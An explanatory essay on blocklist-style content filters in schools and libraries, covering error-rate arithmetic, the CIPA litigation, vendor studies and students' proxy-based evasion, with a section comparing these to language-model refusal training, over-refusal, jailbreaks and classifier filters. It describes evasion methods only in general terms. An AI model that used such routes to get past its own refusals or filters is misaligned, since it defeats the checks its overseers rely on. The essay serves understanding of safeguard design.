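# What decades of school and workplace filter evasion reveal about blocklist-style safeguards

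## How a blocklist works and how its failures are counted

A content filter is software that stops people from reaching or sending certain material. Schools, libraries, parents and employers have used such filters since the mid-1990s. Most use a blocklist, which is a list of addresses, words or patterns that the filter refuses while letting everything else through. The Markup's *Online censorship in schools is more pervasive than expected, new data shows* (2025) notes that virtually all American schools have a filter. They have one because the Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 makes filtering a condition of federal discounts on internet access. Employers also use data-loss prevention (DLP) software, which inspects outgoing mail, files and uploads for material that the organisation does not want to leave. People with little technical skill have repeatedly got past all these kinds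 of filter. Since about 2022, companies that offer AI language models have had a comparable problem with users who want answers the models are supposed to refuse.

### One request, from the browser to the log

When a student at a school computer types in the address of a gambling site, the browser sends the request through a central point on the school's network, where a filter compares the address with its list. The filter's vendor gives each address on the list a category, such as gambling, weapons or web-based email, and the school decides which categories to block. Turner (2021) explains in *An investigation into the efficacy of URL content filtering systems* that an entry can cover a whole site, one page or a single image. Three leading vendors had between 200,000 and 600,000 addresses on their lists when the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania issued its *Children's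 Internet Protection Act (CIPA) Ruling* (2002), after a trial about filters in public libraries.

If the list has no entry for the address, some filters go on to match words on the page. Turner points out that a keyword rule ignores context, so it blocks sex education along with pornography and lets explicit pictures through. The student then sees either a screen announcing the block or the page itself, with no sign that a filter was there.

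A blocked request leaves a line in a log. Turner, who studied a high school in Western Australia, prints one from 30 November 2010, time-stamped 05:07:25. It lists a username, the computer's network address, the browser (Firefox on a Mac), the file requested from a Facebook server, the name of the rule that matched ("Deny Access to URL sets STUDENTS") and the result, "Denied". The file was a script that many other websites embedded in their pages at the time, so the student may not have tried to visit Facebook. England's official standard for schools, *Filtering and monitoring*, now requires logs to record much the same information: the device, the time, the search term or content, and where possible the person.

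An allowlist permits only the pages it names, so a new page stays blocked until someone approves it, and a teacher who wants it for a lesson has to wait. A blocklist leaves a new page open until someone finds it, judges it and sends a new entry to every customer. Its keepers therefore have to chase new material for as long as the list is in use, and someone who wants to get through needs only one address that the list lacks. In 2002 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania put the growth of the web at 1.5 million pages a day, against review staffs of between eight and a few dozen people per company.

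Vendors have long tried to block pages that nobody has listed by using classifiers, which are models trained on examples to judge whether a text, page or request belongs to a forbidden class. Training uses documents that people have already sorted into groups, and gives each word or other feature a weight according to how well it separates those groups. The finished model assigns any new document a probability of belonging to the forbidden class, and the operator chooses the probability at which the filter blocks. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2026) now expects school filters to judge content by meaning and context, including harmful content inside sites that the school otherwise permits, where a list of addresses does not help. It also warns that most traffic is encrypted, and that a filter may be unable to analyse what it cannot decrypt.

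### Two kinds of error, and what to divide by

Underblocking means letting through material that the rule aims to stop, a false negative. Overblocking means stopping material outside the rule's aim, a false positive. Reducing one tends to increase the other. A rule that blocks every page containing the word "sex" misses little pornography but also blocks many medical and legal pages. A rule that blocks only pages containing a whole phrase from a pornographic advertisement blocks few legitimate pages but misses much more pornography. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania gave an extreme example of each: a filter that allows only the *Sesame Street* website never underblocks, and a filter that blocks a single pornographic site, rechecked daily, never overblocks.

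Vendors and testers usually quote the block rate, the share of forbidden items in a test set that a filter stops. The block rate alone is a poor guide to what happens in use. Suppose that people on a filtered network make 1,000,000 requests, of which 1% are for forbidden pages. The filter stops 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly stops 2% of the rest.

| Requests | Stopped | Let through | Total |
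|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Permitted | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

The filter handles 98% of all requests correctly, yet 19,800 of its 29,300 blocks, about two in three, are mistakes. Permitted requests outnumber forbidden ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly blocking just 2% of them produces more mistaken blocks than correct ones. This is called the base-rate effect. Blocking 99% of forbidden requests instead of 95% would still leave about two blocks in three wrong. To bring that share down to one in two, the vendor would have to cut mistaken blocks from 2% of permitted requests to just under 1%.

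The same filter would look excellent in a laboratory, only because the mix of requests would be different. Turner describes a trial of a neural-network classifier by Patel and colleagues (2019) that used 1,000 objectionable and 1,000 harmless pages. On those pages, the filter in the table would make 950 correct blocks and 20 wrong ones, so about one block in fifty would be a mistake.

The choice of denominator can distort a result just as badly. The 500 missed pages in the table are 5% of the forbidden requests, the usual measure of underblocking, but only 0.05% of everything the filter let through. In the library trial, the government's expert, Cory Finnell, used the second method. He sampled 159 sites that library users in Westerville, Ohio, had reached, found one that the filter should have stopped, and reported underblocking of 0.6%. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania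 refused to accept the figure, partly because of the denominator and partly because people who know about a filter may not try the worst sites. Overblocking also has two correct figures in the table, 2% of permitted requests and 68% of blocks.

Rates of mistaken blocks in real use vary widely. The closest parallel to the two-in-three result comes from monitoring, in which software watches what students write and alerts staff without blocking anything. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reported for the Associated Press that the monitoring company Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents to the Lawrence, Kansas, school district in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, and more than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. In the library logs, by contrast, Finnell counted only 5% to 15% of blocked sites as errors, which the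 court took as a minimum. Part of the gap probably comes from the base rate. Very few students who type on school accounts intend suicide or violence, whereas a larger share of library users look for pornography.

Complaints are a poor way to count overblocking. The Fulton County Library received about six requests a year to unblock something, which the court attributed to users' embarrassment at having to ask a librarian. By contrast, about 70% of teachers and a similar share of high school students said in the Center for Democracy & Technology's latest annual survey that filters get in the way of assignments, The Markup reported.

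Exposure is how much forbidden material the people behind a filter see by any route, including a friend's phone. Parents and schools care about exposure, which can stay high even when the block rate is perfect. Turner calls block rate a measure of efficiency and exposure a measure of efficacy. At the Australian school, Turner found that the filter refused every listed site students requested directly, but 95% of students in the 2010 logs reached listed sites through another server.

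### Four ways through

Forbidden material can reach a user because the list omits it, a classifier mislabels it, the safeguard was never applied, or the user deliberately gets past the safeguard. Here, "evasion" means only the last of these.

Blocklists and classifiers can both fail without anyone trying to evade the filter. A student might follow a link to a site that opened last week and may not be on the list yet. Classifiers can also misjudge a page. In 2002, vendors' automatic tools analyzed only text, so they had no basis for classifying a page of explicit photographs without words.

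Safeguards that never applied are easy to overlook because they leave little trace. After a school buys a filter, a batch of tablets, a guest network or an app can fall outside it. *Filtering and monitoring* tells English schools to check across devices, sites and user accounts that no one has changed or deactivated the system. At Turner's school, a new employee changed the settings and left the filter inactive. Nobody noticed until the next visit to collect data, and the logs have a seven-month gap.

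Users most often evade a filter by sending the request through another server. A proxy fetches a page for the user, so the filter can check only the proxy's address. A virtual private network (VPN) is an encrypted connection to another server, which hides the sites visited from the local network. Both also have ordinary uses, so evasion is hard to count. In November 2025 the polling firm Opinium surveyed 2,018 British children for Childnet's *Young people's use of VPNs* (2025), and 15% of those aged 8 to 10 used a VPN, rising to 27% at ages 15 to 17. The figures don't measure how many of them used it to get past a filter.

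Logs have the same weakness, since they record the route a connection took but rarely show what the user intended. Turner suspected that many of the students who got around the school's filter did so unwittingly, on computers that someone had already set up to bypass it. If so, a figure such as 95% shows how widely one configuration had spread and is poor evidence of how many teenagers set out to break a rule.

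Different kinds of failure also need different remedies. Adding entries closes gaps in a list, and better training reduces a classifier's errors, but neither helps when a tablet's traffic doesn't pass through the filter. Evasion is harder to fix because the people evading the filter adapt to each fix.

### The user who copies

The typical evader in this history is a pupil who wants a game or a chat site during the school day, or an employee who wants to finish a job at home. These people have a strong motive and little skill. They can follow instructions from a friend or a web page but seldom invent a method. The consequences of failure are minor, often just another block screen, and they can try again the next day.

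An expert attacker, by contrast, can study an unfamiliar safeguard, find a flaw in it, and look for another once someone repairs the first. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, calls this partly bravado, but the group did understand the systems it talked about. Hackers' contemptuous term for people who can only run tools that others wrote is "script kiddies". In Schneier's terms, script kiddies have the ability without the skill, and computers keep widening the gap between the two.

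The "class break", a flaw that opens every system of a type at once, connects these two kinds of people. *Class Breaks* (Schneier, 2016) explains the idea by comparing mechanical and electronic door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and each lock has to be picked separately. But when someone finds a design flaw in an electronic hotel lock and publishes software that exploits it, anyone can open every door with that lock. A filter that thousands of schools share has the same weakness, so one capable person may be enough to supply everyone else with a way around it.

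There is little evidence on how much skill school rule-breakers use, and the best of it concerns a related offence, data breaches caused by insiders. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), examined such breaches in education. Schools Week's *Pupils behind more than half of 'insider' school cyber attacks* reports that there were 215 cases between January 2022 and August 2024, and that students caused 57% of them. According to the ICO's *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks*, only 5% of incidents involved sophisticated techniques to bypass security controls, while 17% resulted from incorrect settings or access rights. In one case, three students aged about 15 or 16 got into a school's records with tools they had downloaded. None of this is filter evasion, and the 5% covers staff as well as pupils, but it is consistent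 with rule-breakers using whatever methods are easily available.

A reader commenting on Schneier's 2026 essay objects that the number of script kiddies doesn't matter, because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. This is true of any single trick. If a thousand students use the same proxy address, administrators can block them all by adding one entry to the blocklist. But all thousand get through until that entry is added, so exposure depends on how long that takes and how soon the next address spreads.

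### Refusals and filters in language models

Refusal training uses examples and feedback to train a language model to decline certain requests. As with a blocklist, developers work from examples of what they want refused, and the model answers whatever it does not treat as forbidden. But the training generalises, so the model will often decline a request in wording that no trainer wrote. Nobody can tell exactly what the trained model will refuse by inspecting it. When the model declines a harmless request, this is called over-refusal, and it is equivalent to overblocking. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works for many requests.

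Input and output filters are separate checks on what a user sends to a language model and what the model writes back. Many are classifiers, which makes them more similar to the school web filter. Like it, they start from examples of forbidden content and generalise, scoring new text by its similarity to those examples without needing an exact match. The operator still has to pick a threshold, and the arithmetic in the table applies unchanged. If one request in a hundred is forbidden, a filter that wrongly blocks 2% of the others will block more harmless requests than harmful ones.

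## The first web filters and their tests, 1995 to 2003

SurfWatch and Cyber Patrol, two of the first commercial web filters, went on sale in 1995, mainly for home computers. Within a few years vendors were also selling filters to schools and libraries by subscription. In 2001 Cyber Patrol cost $1,950 for 100 terminals. Customers paid for a fairly simple program that looked up addresses and for updates to its blocklist, which was very hard to keep accurate. The fullest account of how vendors compiled their lists comes from the 2002 trial over the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), because lawyers questioned staff from three of the companies.

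### How an address got onto the list

Vendors first had to find pages to review, a stage that the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania called "harvesting". They typed keywords into search engines, followed links from directories of sexually explicit sites, checked newly registered domain names, bought lists from other firms and went through their own customers' access logs. Software then followed the links on the pages they had found. Each round found fewer new sites, because links on the web tend to lead to the same places. In the court's illustration, the links from one batch of 1,000 sites might lead to 500 new adult sites, and those from the next 1,000 to only 250. If no known page linked to a site, vendors would probably learn of it only from a customer's report or log, even though the site's owner could email the address to any number of people.

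In the next stage, sorting, software scored the text of each page, and in most cases a person then chose the category. *Expert Report of Benjamin Edelman*, which Edelman wrote for the libraries' side while he was a Harvard student, lists about 40 reviewers at SurfControl (the maker of Cyber Patrol), 12 at N2H2 and eight at SmartFilter. Many had other duties too. N2H2 expected each reviewer to handle about 50 sites an hour. One company told the court that 10,000 to 30,000 pages entered its queue each day and that people reviewed all but 2% or 3% of them. At N2H2's pace, even 10,000 pages would take two dozen people eight hours.

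To save time, reviewers judged a whole site by its front page and gave every page the same category, so the political interviews on Playboy's site had the same label as the photographs. Sometimes one section determined the label for the whole site. N2H2, for example, filed all of Salon.com, a news and culture magazine, under "Sex, Profanity" because it ran a regular column about sex. Some lists also included IP addresses, and a hosting company could keep hundreds of thousands of unrelated sites at one address.

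N2H2 admitted adding some sites to its pornography category on its software's recommendation alone. Edelman suspected that vendors skipped human review more often than they said. Cyber Patrol and Websense both classed as sexual the-strippers.com, the site of a business that strips varnish from furniture.

Once a vendor had categorized a site, it usually left the category unchanged. N2H2 reviewed a site again only when a customer complained, and SurfControl only when its staff had time. If a pornographic site closed and someone else took over its address, the new site was blocked too. Customers could not find these mistakes by reading the list, because vendors treated it as a trade secret and encrypted it. A librarian could test addresses one by one and add or remove entries locally, but could not see what else a category contained. Vendors generally did not notify the owners of the sites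 they blocked. Secrecy hindered users less, because they could find out whether the filter blocked an address by trying it.

### CIPA in Congress and the courts

Congress passed CIPA in December 2000. To get the federal E-rate discount, schools and libraries had to certify that they ran a "technology protection measure" on their computers. It had to guard against obscene images and child pornography and, when minors were using the computer, against images "harmful to minors". The law covered only images, but none of the four products Edelman tested could block images alone, and none had categories that matched the legal definitions. Staff from three vendors agreed under questioning that they could not guarantee their products blocked only what the law targeted. The law's definition of a protection measure set no minimum block rate, so schools and libraries could certify that they ran a filter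 without showing how well it worked.

The American Library Association and others challenged the law's provisions for public libraries, but nobody challenged those for schools. In May 2002 the US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania struck down the library provisions because it found that any reasonably effective filter would also block a substantial amount of speech that the First Amendment protects. The judges preferred milder measures, such as placing screens out of others' sight or having a librarian tap a user on the shoulder. Neither side had produced numbers comparing these measures with filters.

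The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2003 by six votes to three. Walsh (2003), in *High Court Upholds Law on Internet Filtering in Libraries*, reported that no opinion won a majority. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four justices, compared filtering to a library's choice of which books to buy. He thought the filters' mistakes raised no constitutional problem because an adult could ask a librarian to turn the filter off. Justices Kennedy and Breyer cast the other two votes. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. American Library Association (2003)*, both relied mainly on this option and invited further lawsuits if a library was slow to turn the filter off when asked. Justice Souter, dissenting, compared filtering to "cutting pages out of an encyclopedia".

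The ruling therefore rested on a remedy for mistakes rather than on a finding that mistakes were rare. That remedy was turning off the filter, which a library that takes E-rate discounts may do only for adults. *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* recommends easy appeals and quick overrides to reduce the harm from errors, some of which it considers inevitable. The surveys it cites found that 95% of American schools and 43% of public libraries used filters, so most of the people whose access was filtered were children.

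### Three error rates for one product

Because the lists were secret, outsiders had to estimate their accuracy by testing addresses. Peacefire, a group that opposed filtering young people's internet access, took its addresses from the official register of .com domains. In *Study of Average Error Rates for Censorware Programs*, Peacefire's founder, Haselton (2000), ran the first 1,000 working domains through SurfWatch and judged 42 of the 51 blocks to be errors because the sites were not pornographic. Haselton then tested four more products.

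| Product | Blocks assessed | Judged wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurfWatch | 51 | 42 | 82% |
| Cyber Patrol | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| SafeServer | 29 | 10 | 34% |
| Bess (N2H2) | 26 | 7 | 27% |
| AOL Parental Controls | 5 | 1 | 20% |

These rates are shares of the domains each filter blocked. SurfWatch's errors were about 4% of all the domains tested. The samples are small. If SurfWatch's 51 blocks were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%, and Haselton conceded that AOL's five were too few for any conclusion. The table also contains evidence of underblocking, since SafeServer correctly blocked 19 sites in the same thousand domains where SurfWatch correctly blocked nine. Unless the sites changed between the tests, SurfWatch blocked fewer than half of the pornographic ones.

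Haselton tested Bess on the second thousand domains because N2H2 appeared to have corrected its errors in the first thousand. When he repeated a September test in October, N2H2 had corrected every error up to domain number 965 and none from number 1,196 onwards. Edelman also posted a list of wrongly blocked pages and later found that Cyber Patrol had unblocked most of them. His records showed that a SurfControl employee had visited the site. These corrections helped the owners of the listed sites but not the owners of other wrongly blocked sites, and they made the published addresses useless for testing the same filter again.

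Edelman had looked for mistakes on a much larger scale, running more than 500,000 addresses through four products between February and October 2001. He took many of them from sections of Yahoo's directory where pornography was unlikely, such as government. At least one product blocked 6,777 of the pages. A team led by Joseph Janes, who taught library science, examined a random sample of 699 and judged 68% of them suitable sources for a public library. The blocked pages included the sites of an orphanage in Honduras and a Buddhist nun, and all four products blocked a page about bad breath. N2H2's filter alone blocked 4,961 of the pages, while only 398 were on all four lists, so the vendors seem to have made largely different mistakes. Edelman had chosen addresses where errors were likely, so his results cannot give an error rate, but they helped the court estimate a minimum of tens of thousands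 of wrongly blocked pages for each product.

Finnell, the government's expert, started from sites that library users had tried to visit. His team checked every site that the filters had blocked during a set period.

| Library | Product | Blocked sites | Judged wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma, Washington | Cyber Patrol | 836 | 53 | 6.3% |
| Westerville, Ohio | Websense | 185 | 27 | 14.6% |
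| Greenville, South Carolina | N2H2 | 1,607 | 87 | 5.4% |

The Greenville row leaves out 67 blocked sites that Finnell put in neither group. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania treated these rates only as minimums, for several reasons. Finnell had kept no copies of the pages, and under cross-examination he admitted that some sites he had counted as correct blocks contained only harmless material. He also judged sites by the vendors' own categories, which were much broader than CIPA's. David Biek, a librarian in Tacoma, had earlier sampled 786 of the blocks that Cyber Patrol made there in October 2000, and by the vendor's definitions he found only 2% of them wrong.

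Cyber Patrol had error rates of 81%, 6% and 2% in tests less than a year apart. Much of the difference is probably because pornography is rarer in a domain register than among the sites that set off a library's filter. Vendors also studied their customers' logs, so their lists were probably more accurate for sites that people visited often. Biek's figure may be lower than Finnell's because he sampled individual blocks, so a popular pornographic site could count many times, while Finnell counted each site once. The log figures are more informative for library users, but the relevant number for the owner of an ordinary .com site was Haselton's 17 wrongly blocked domains in 1,000, or 1.7%.

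### The price of a stricter setting

Unlike these tests, a study by Caroline Richardson, Paul Resnick and Derek Hansen measured what a school gained or lost by making its filter stricter. They did it for the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health charity, and it appeared in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in December 2002. They searched for 24 health topics, and for pornography, on six popular search engines. This produced a test set of 3,053 health sites and 516 pornographic ones, according to *See No Evil*, the Communication Initiative's summary of the foundation's version of the study. The researchers tested six filtering products on these sites, each at three settings. The loosest blocked only pornography. The intermediate setting, modelled on one statewide school network, added subjects such as nudity, drugs and hate material. The strictest covered every category that a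 school or library might plausibly block, including tobacco, swimsuits and dating.

PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002) reported the average percentages across the six products. The site counts below are those percentages multiplied by the number of sites in the test set.

| | Loosest setting | Strictest setting | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic sites blocked | 87% (449) | 91% (470) | 4 points (21 sites) |
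| Health sites wrongly blocked | 1.4% (43) | 24% (733) | 22.6 points (690 sites) |

For each additional percentage point of pornographic sites blocked, the strictest setting thus wrongly blocked about 5.7 more percentage points of health sites. Because the published figures are rounded, the true number could be anywhere from about 4.5 to 7.5. In the test set, this meant about 33 more health sites wrongly blocked for each additional pornographic site blocked. That ratio would differ with another mix of sites, because the test set held six times as many health sites as pornographic ones.

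Wrongful blocking was even more common for sexual health sites. Women's eNews' *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information* (2002) reported that filters wrongly blocked 9% of these sites at the loosest setting and as much as 50% at the strictest, an increase of about ten percentage points for each additional point of pornography blocked. Government Technology reported that some filters at the strictest setting blocked a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention page on genital herpes, and Symantec's product blocked a National Institutes of Health fact sheet on herpes even at its loosest setting.

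The tradeoff was so poor because the researchers made the filters stricter by switching on more categories, not by lowering a classifier's threshold. Blocking tobacco and dating does little to catch pornography that the vendor has missed, but it does block pages about smoking and relationships. Many of the 690 extra health sites blocked may have been in the right category by the vendor's own definitions. If so, better classification would not have unblocked them, but a school could have done so by changing a setting.

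In the CIPA trial, the court gave little weight to two studies that drew their sites from keyword searches, because those sites might not resemble the ones library users visit. This objection applies less to the study by Richardson and colleagues, who wanted to know what happens when someone searches for health information. Their searches also indicated how much protection such a person needed. According to the Communication Initiative, they found that people looking for health information seldom ran into pornography by accident.

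### What vendors and critics made of the figures

N2H2, which had 40% of the school market, said in a press release that the study "scores a major victory" for filtering, according to InternetNews's *Study: Net Filtering Blocks Useful Content*. Its public relations manager, David Burt, told reporters that filters "block a little of what they're not supposed to block". Donna Rice Hughes of Enough Is Enough, a group that campaigns for online safety, also took the results as evidence that filters worked. They had a good case at the loosest setting, where filters blocked 87% of pornography and 1.4% of health sites. KFF's *See No Evil* (2002), the foundation's own summary, agrees that filters can block pornography without seriously obstructing health research, unless they are set to their most restrictive levels.

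Only one of the 20 school districts and library systems that the researchers surveyed used the setting that gave filters their best results, InternetNews reported. The 24% figure wasn't typical either, because the strictest setting was deliberately extreme. If the statewide network used as the model for the intermediate setting was typical, the average school wrongly blocked about 5% of health sites, and 20% to 27% of the results for "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". Those rates are high enough for teenagers to notice. In an earlier Kaiser survey, nearly half of the 15- to 17-year-olds who had looked for health information online said that a filter had blocked them from a site that wasn't pornographic. Resnick told PBS NewsHour that schools and libraries should choose their settings through a "public and open process".

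Critics made larger claims, some of which went beyond the evidence. Emily Sheketoff of the American Library Association saw conservative political bias in what the filters blocked. But the study recorded only which pages were blocked, not why, and a crude rule about sexual words could produce the same pattern without political intent. A study of school filters published by the digital-rights group EFF found at least one inappropriate block for every page blocked as advertised. That count included pages that the vendor had categorised correctly but that the researchers thought did not merit blocking, so it mixed the filter's errors with disagreements about policy. NCAC, an American anti-censorship coalition, published a review of almost 100 tests and studies, and argued that filters still had to operate by keywords. But in the products examined at the CIPA trial, vendors used keywords to help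 find and sort pages, while the filter itself matched addresses.

### Tests without a user

Haselton, Edelman and Richardson's team each ran a fixed list of addresses through a filter and recorded which ones it blocked. None tested what would happen if a person kept trying to reach forbidden material. Finnell and Biek used the records of real library users, but they checked whether the filter had judged each site correctly and did not look for attempts to get around it.

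If a teenager tried one pornographic site after another, and each had the same chance of getting through as a site in the Kaiser test, blocking 87% of them would still leave an even chance of reaching one by the fifth attempt. The strictest setting would delay that until the eighth attempt, but it would block about 17 times as many health sites as the loosest setting.

Nancy Willard, who taught online safety at a centre in Oregon, made a similar point more bluntly when she told Women's eNews, "Filtering provides about two minutes of protection on an unsupervised computer". She gave no measurement to support the two-minute figure, and nobody else had one to compare it with.

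The vendors knew that people evaded their products. By 2001 Cyber Patrol had a category called "Remote Proxies", and SmartFilter had one called "Anonymizers/Translators", for proxies and similar services. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania called these "loophole" sites and noted that vendors had no good way to deal with them. Blocking them cut users off from a vast number of innocent pages, while leaving even one open might give users access to any page on the web. Whether a filter's score on a test list was 87% or 91% made little difference to a student who knew of an unblocked loophole site.

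Edelman wrote in 2001 that filters installed on a single machine, such as a home computer, were easier to bypass than network filters, because instructions and programs for doing so were available on the web. The Heritage Foundation's *Parents' Survey* still lists children's ability to disable or get around filters as one of the software's main weaknesses. In 2003 Peacefire, which had until then mostly documented the filters' mistakes, began distributing its own bypass program, Circumventor.

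## Proxies in schools and how one trick reaches everyone, 2003 to 2012

Circumventor turned an ordinary Windows computer with an unfiltered connection, such as one at home, into a proxy. A student at school typed the home computer's address into a browser and used the proxy to request any page on the web. The school's filter let the request through because the home computer's address was not on its blocklist. The address of the page the student wanted was inside the request, where a simple address filter did not check it.

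A list of addresses works because an address normally indicates what the user will see. A proxy can deliver any page on the web from its own address, so that address no longer indicates which page the user is viewing. The vendor can add the proxy to the list, but users can still reach the same pages through any other proxy.

Proxies predate 2003. Roberts, Zuckerman and Palfrey (2009), in *2007 Circumvention Landscape Report*, write that hundreds of simple proxy websites already existed around 1996, when Haselton founded Peacefire as a 17-year-old high school student. In December 2000, just as Congress passed CIPA, Haselton's *Universal Censorware-Bypass Program* (2000) announced a Peacefire program that disabled all the popular Windows filters at the click of a button. That program targeted filters installed on the user's own computer, whereas a proxy also worked against a filter on a school's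 network.

Circumventor's main contribution was to let many more people run a proxy. Setting one up had usually taken an expert, but Trotter (2003), in *Anti-Censorship Tool Would Evade Porn Filters*, reported that someone with modest computer skills could now do it in a few minutes. The US government had paid for the work. The International Broadcasting Bureau, which oversaw the Voice of America, wanted a tool for people in countries such as China and Cuba. Its program manager, Ken Berman, was uneasy about domestic use and told Trotter, "We don't want to put taxpayer dollars into helping people browse porn."

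Haselton predicted that vendors would find a way to defeat Circumventor in "a few months", that their customers would then have to install upgrades, and that people would soon devise more tools. David Burt of N2H2 agreed that the program worked. He said the company's Bess filter would detect a Circumventor machine if "a substantial number of people" started using it, but conceded that a student who set one up at home for ten friends could probably get them past the filter. At that point nobody had reported Circumventor being used in a school.

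### Why new proxies outran the lists

Burt is right that popular proxies soon stand out in filter logs, while an address that ten friends share may never attract attention. Roberts and colleagues make the same point about Psiphon, a later tool of this kind, which was harder for governments to block because very few people used any one of its proxies.

Publicly announced proxies survived for a different reason, the delay between a vendor blocklisting a site and a school installing the updated list. In October 2005, Haselton told Peacefire's members about a new proxy website and said he expected all the major vendors to blocklist it (*bypass blocking software with StupidCensorship.com*, 2005). He thought it would still work in many places because, on a high proportion of filtered computers, the update subscription had expired or administrators rarely installed the updates. Members could also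 sign up for an email whenever he opened another site, and vendors could presumably find the new addresses easily by joining the same mailing list.

The following year, according to Computerworld's *Filter circumvention software pays people to install*, Haselton offered US$10 to anyone who installed Circumventor, sent him the address and kept the proxy running for at least a week. He would then pass the address to about 20,000 subscribers, including, in his words, victims of "totalitarian dictatorships such as China, North Korea, and high school". Each new proxy therefore cost a twentieth of a cent per subscriber. To block each one, filter vendors had to find the address, check it and send an update to every customer.

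M86 Security, a company that monitored proxy sites, was tracking 7,111 of them in 2006 and 91,490 in 2009, according to the BBC's *Pupils 'bypassing school internet security'*. Part of the increase may reflect better detection, and M86 stood to gain from reporting a large number. Taken at face value, the count grew by about 77 a day. At that rate, if each new proxy takes a week to reach a school's blocklist, about 540 are unblocked at any moment. A student needs only one, and about 77 would still be unblocked if the delay were cut to a day.

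Independent evidence also suggests that the people keeping the lists were slow to update them. By 2009, Roberts and colleagues, who were studying national censorship, had some evidence that governments were not blocking simple web proxies quickly, and that these proxies probably accounted for at least as much use as the sophisticated tools they had tested. They had initially assumed that few people would rely on simple proxies, because users would have to keep finding new ones as governments blocked the old. Every developer they spoke to relied to some degree on creating proxies faster than the censors could block them, a strategy they called "Whack a Mole".

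Schools could do more than list proxies one at a time, but the stronger measures blocked more legitimate material. Becta, the British government's agency for school technology, told ITPro's *Kids bypass school internet security controls* that suppliers offered options ranging from a basic list of known proxies to a block on all associated encrypted web traffic. It warned that schools could end up blocking their own webmail or learning platform. Pupils who spoke to the BBC mostly agreed that newer monitoring systems had made usable proxies harder to find, but said they would keep trying.

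Students who used a stranger's proxy took a risk, because whoever runs a proxy can monitor what passes through it. When the security company Symantec scanned a random selection of free proxies for the BBC, it found one site hosting a program that could give criminals access to a visitor's computer. Pupils in the class were surprised to hear this. If a school's filter also blocked malicious sites, students who bypassed it to play a game lost that protection.

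### How many pupils used them

When the BBC asked one secondary school class who had heard of proxy servers, every pupil raised a hand. One pupil said that everyone knew at least four proxies, shared them, and had another ready when the school blocked the one in use.

In 2008 SmoothWall, which sold web filters to schools, posted an informal poll on Facebook in which 49% of 13- to 17-year-olds admitted using "illicit tools" to reach blocked sites at school. The tools included encrypted tunnelling programs as well as proxies. Schaffhauser (2008), in *UK Schools Still Need Help Guaranteeing Web Safety*, adds that 40% of those who admitted it were girls, and that 55% of respondents had seen someone looking at adult material on a classroom computer. The 49% figure is probably inflated, because teenagers chose whether to answer and because the poll reached only users of Facebook, a kind of site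 that schools often blocked.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, which did not sell filters, found that 18% of 12- to 15-year-olds knew how to bypass internet filters, Tech Monitor reported. The two surveys' figures are hard to reconcile, even though they covered different ages and asked different questions, and a pupil might well use a friend's proxy address without claiming to know how to bypass a filter. If 18% of those aged 13 to 15 had used tools to bypass filters and each year group were the same size, more than 95% of 16- and 17-year-olds would have had to use them to bring the average up to SmoothWall's 49%. SmoothWall's figure is best read as a sign that the practice was common among the teenagers who answered.

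Even the Ofcom figure is far higher than the estimate for people living under national censorship, where Roberts and colleagues guessed that fewer than 2% used circumvention tools because the tools were slow, often needed installation and spread mainly by inefficient word of mouth, and because using them could lead to prison in some countries. A British pupil could use a web page that needed no installation, got its address from a classmate and risked a much milder punishment.

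### A 95% block rate and a 30-minute bypass

In March 2007 a US federal judge, Lowell Reed, blocked the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, which made it a crime for commercial websites to let minors see sexually explicit material that was harmful to them. To defend the law, the government had to show that filters at home would not protect minors at least as well with less harm to free speech. The government had defended filters in the library trial of 2002, but now its lawyers stressed the filters' mistakes, while the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued that filters worked. Reed (2007), in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Gonzales*, sided with the ACLU and found that filters generally stop about 95% of sexually explicit material.

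The 95% figure was based on the testimony of one expert for the ACLU, Dr Cranor. Tests by the government's expert, Mewett, show how much the figure depends on which pages are chosen.

| Source of the sexually explicit pages | Blocked by AOL's filter | Blocked by the other filters |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular searches | 98.7% | 87.4% to 98.6% |
| Random sample of searches | 93.8% | 56.6% to 90% |
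| Random pages from search engines' indexes | about 91% | 39.8% to 87.6% |

Cranor's figure is therefore about right for pages that people often find, and too high for obscure ones. Reed thought the popular pages mattered more, since a child was more likely to come across them. But like the earlier fixed-list tests, all of these measured how a working filter handled a set of pages.

Reed thought evasion was difficult for children, because disabling a filter or successfully using a proxy took technical expertise. He noted that vendors watched the web for new methods and added protections against them. He also found that a proxy could not defeat a filter that analysed the content of each page as it arrived. That is correct as long as the filter can read the page. By 2008, according to ITPro, British pupils were passing round a small program on USB sticks that encrypted the connection, which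 prevented such a filter from reading the pages.

Five months after Reed's ruling, Australia began offering every household a free filter under a scheme called NetAlert. iTnews' *Child beats Australia's national porn filter* put its cost at A$84 million and reported that Tom Wood, a 16-year-old from Melbourne, had beaten one of the filters in just 30 minutes. The toolbar stayed on the screen, so a parent would think the filter was still working. The government then added an Australian-made filter to its list, and Wood got past it in 40 minutes, according to Reason's *What's Wrong with Australia?*

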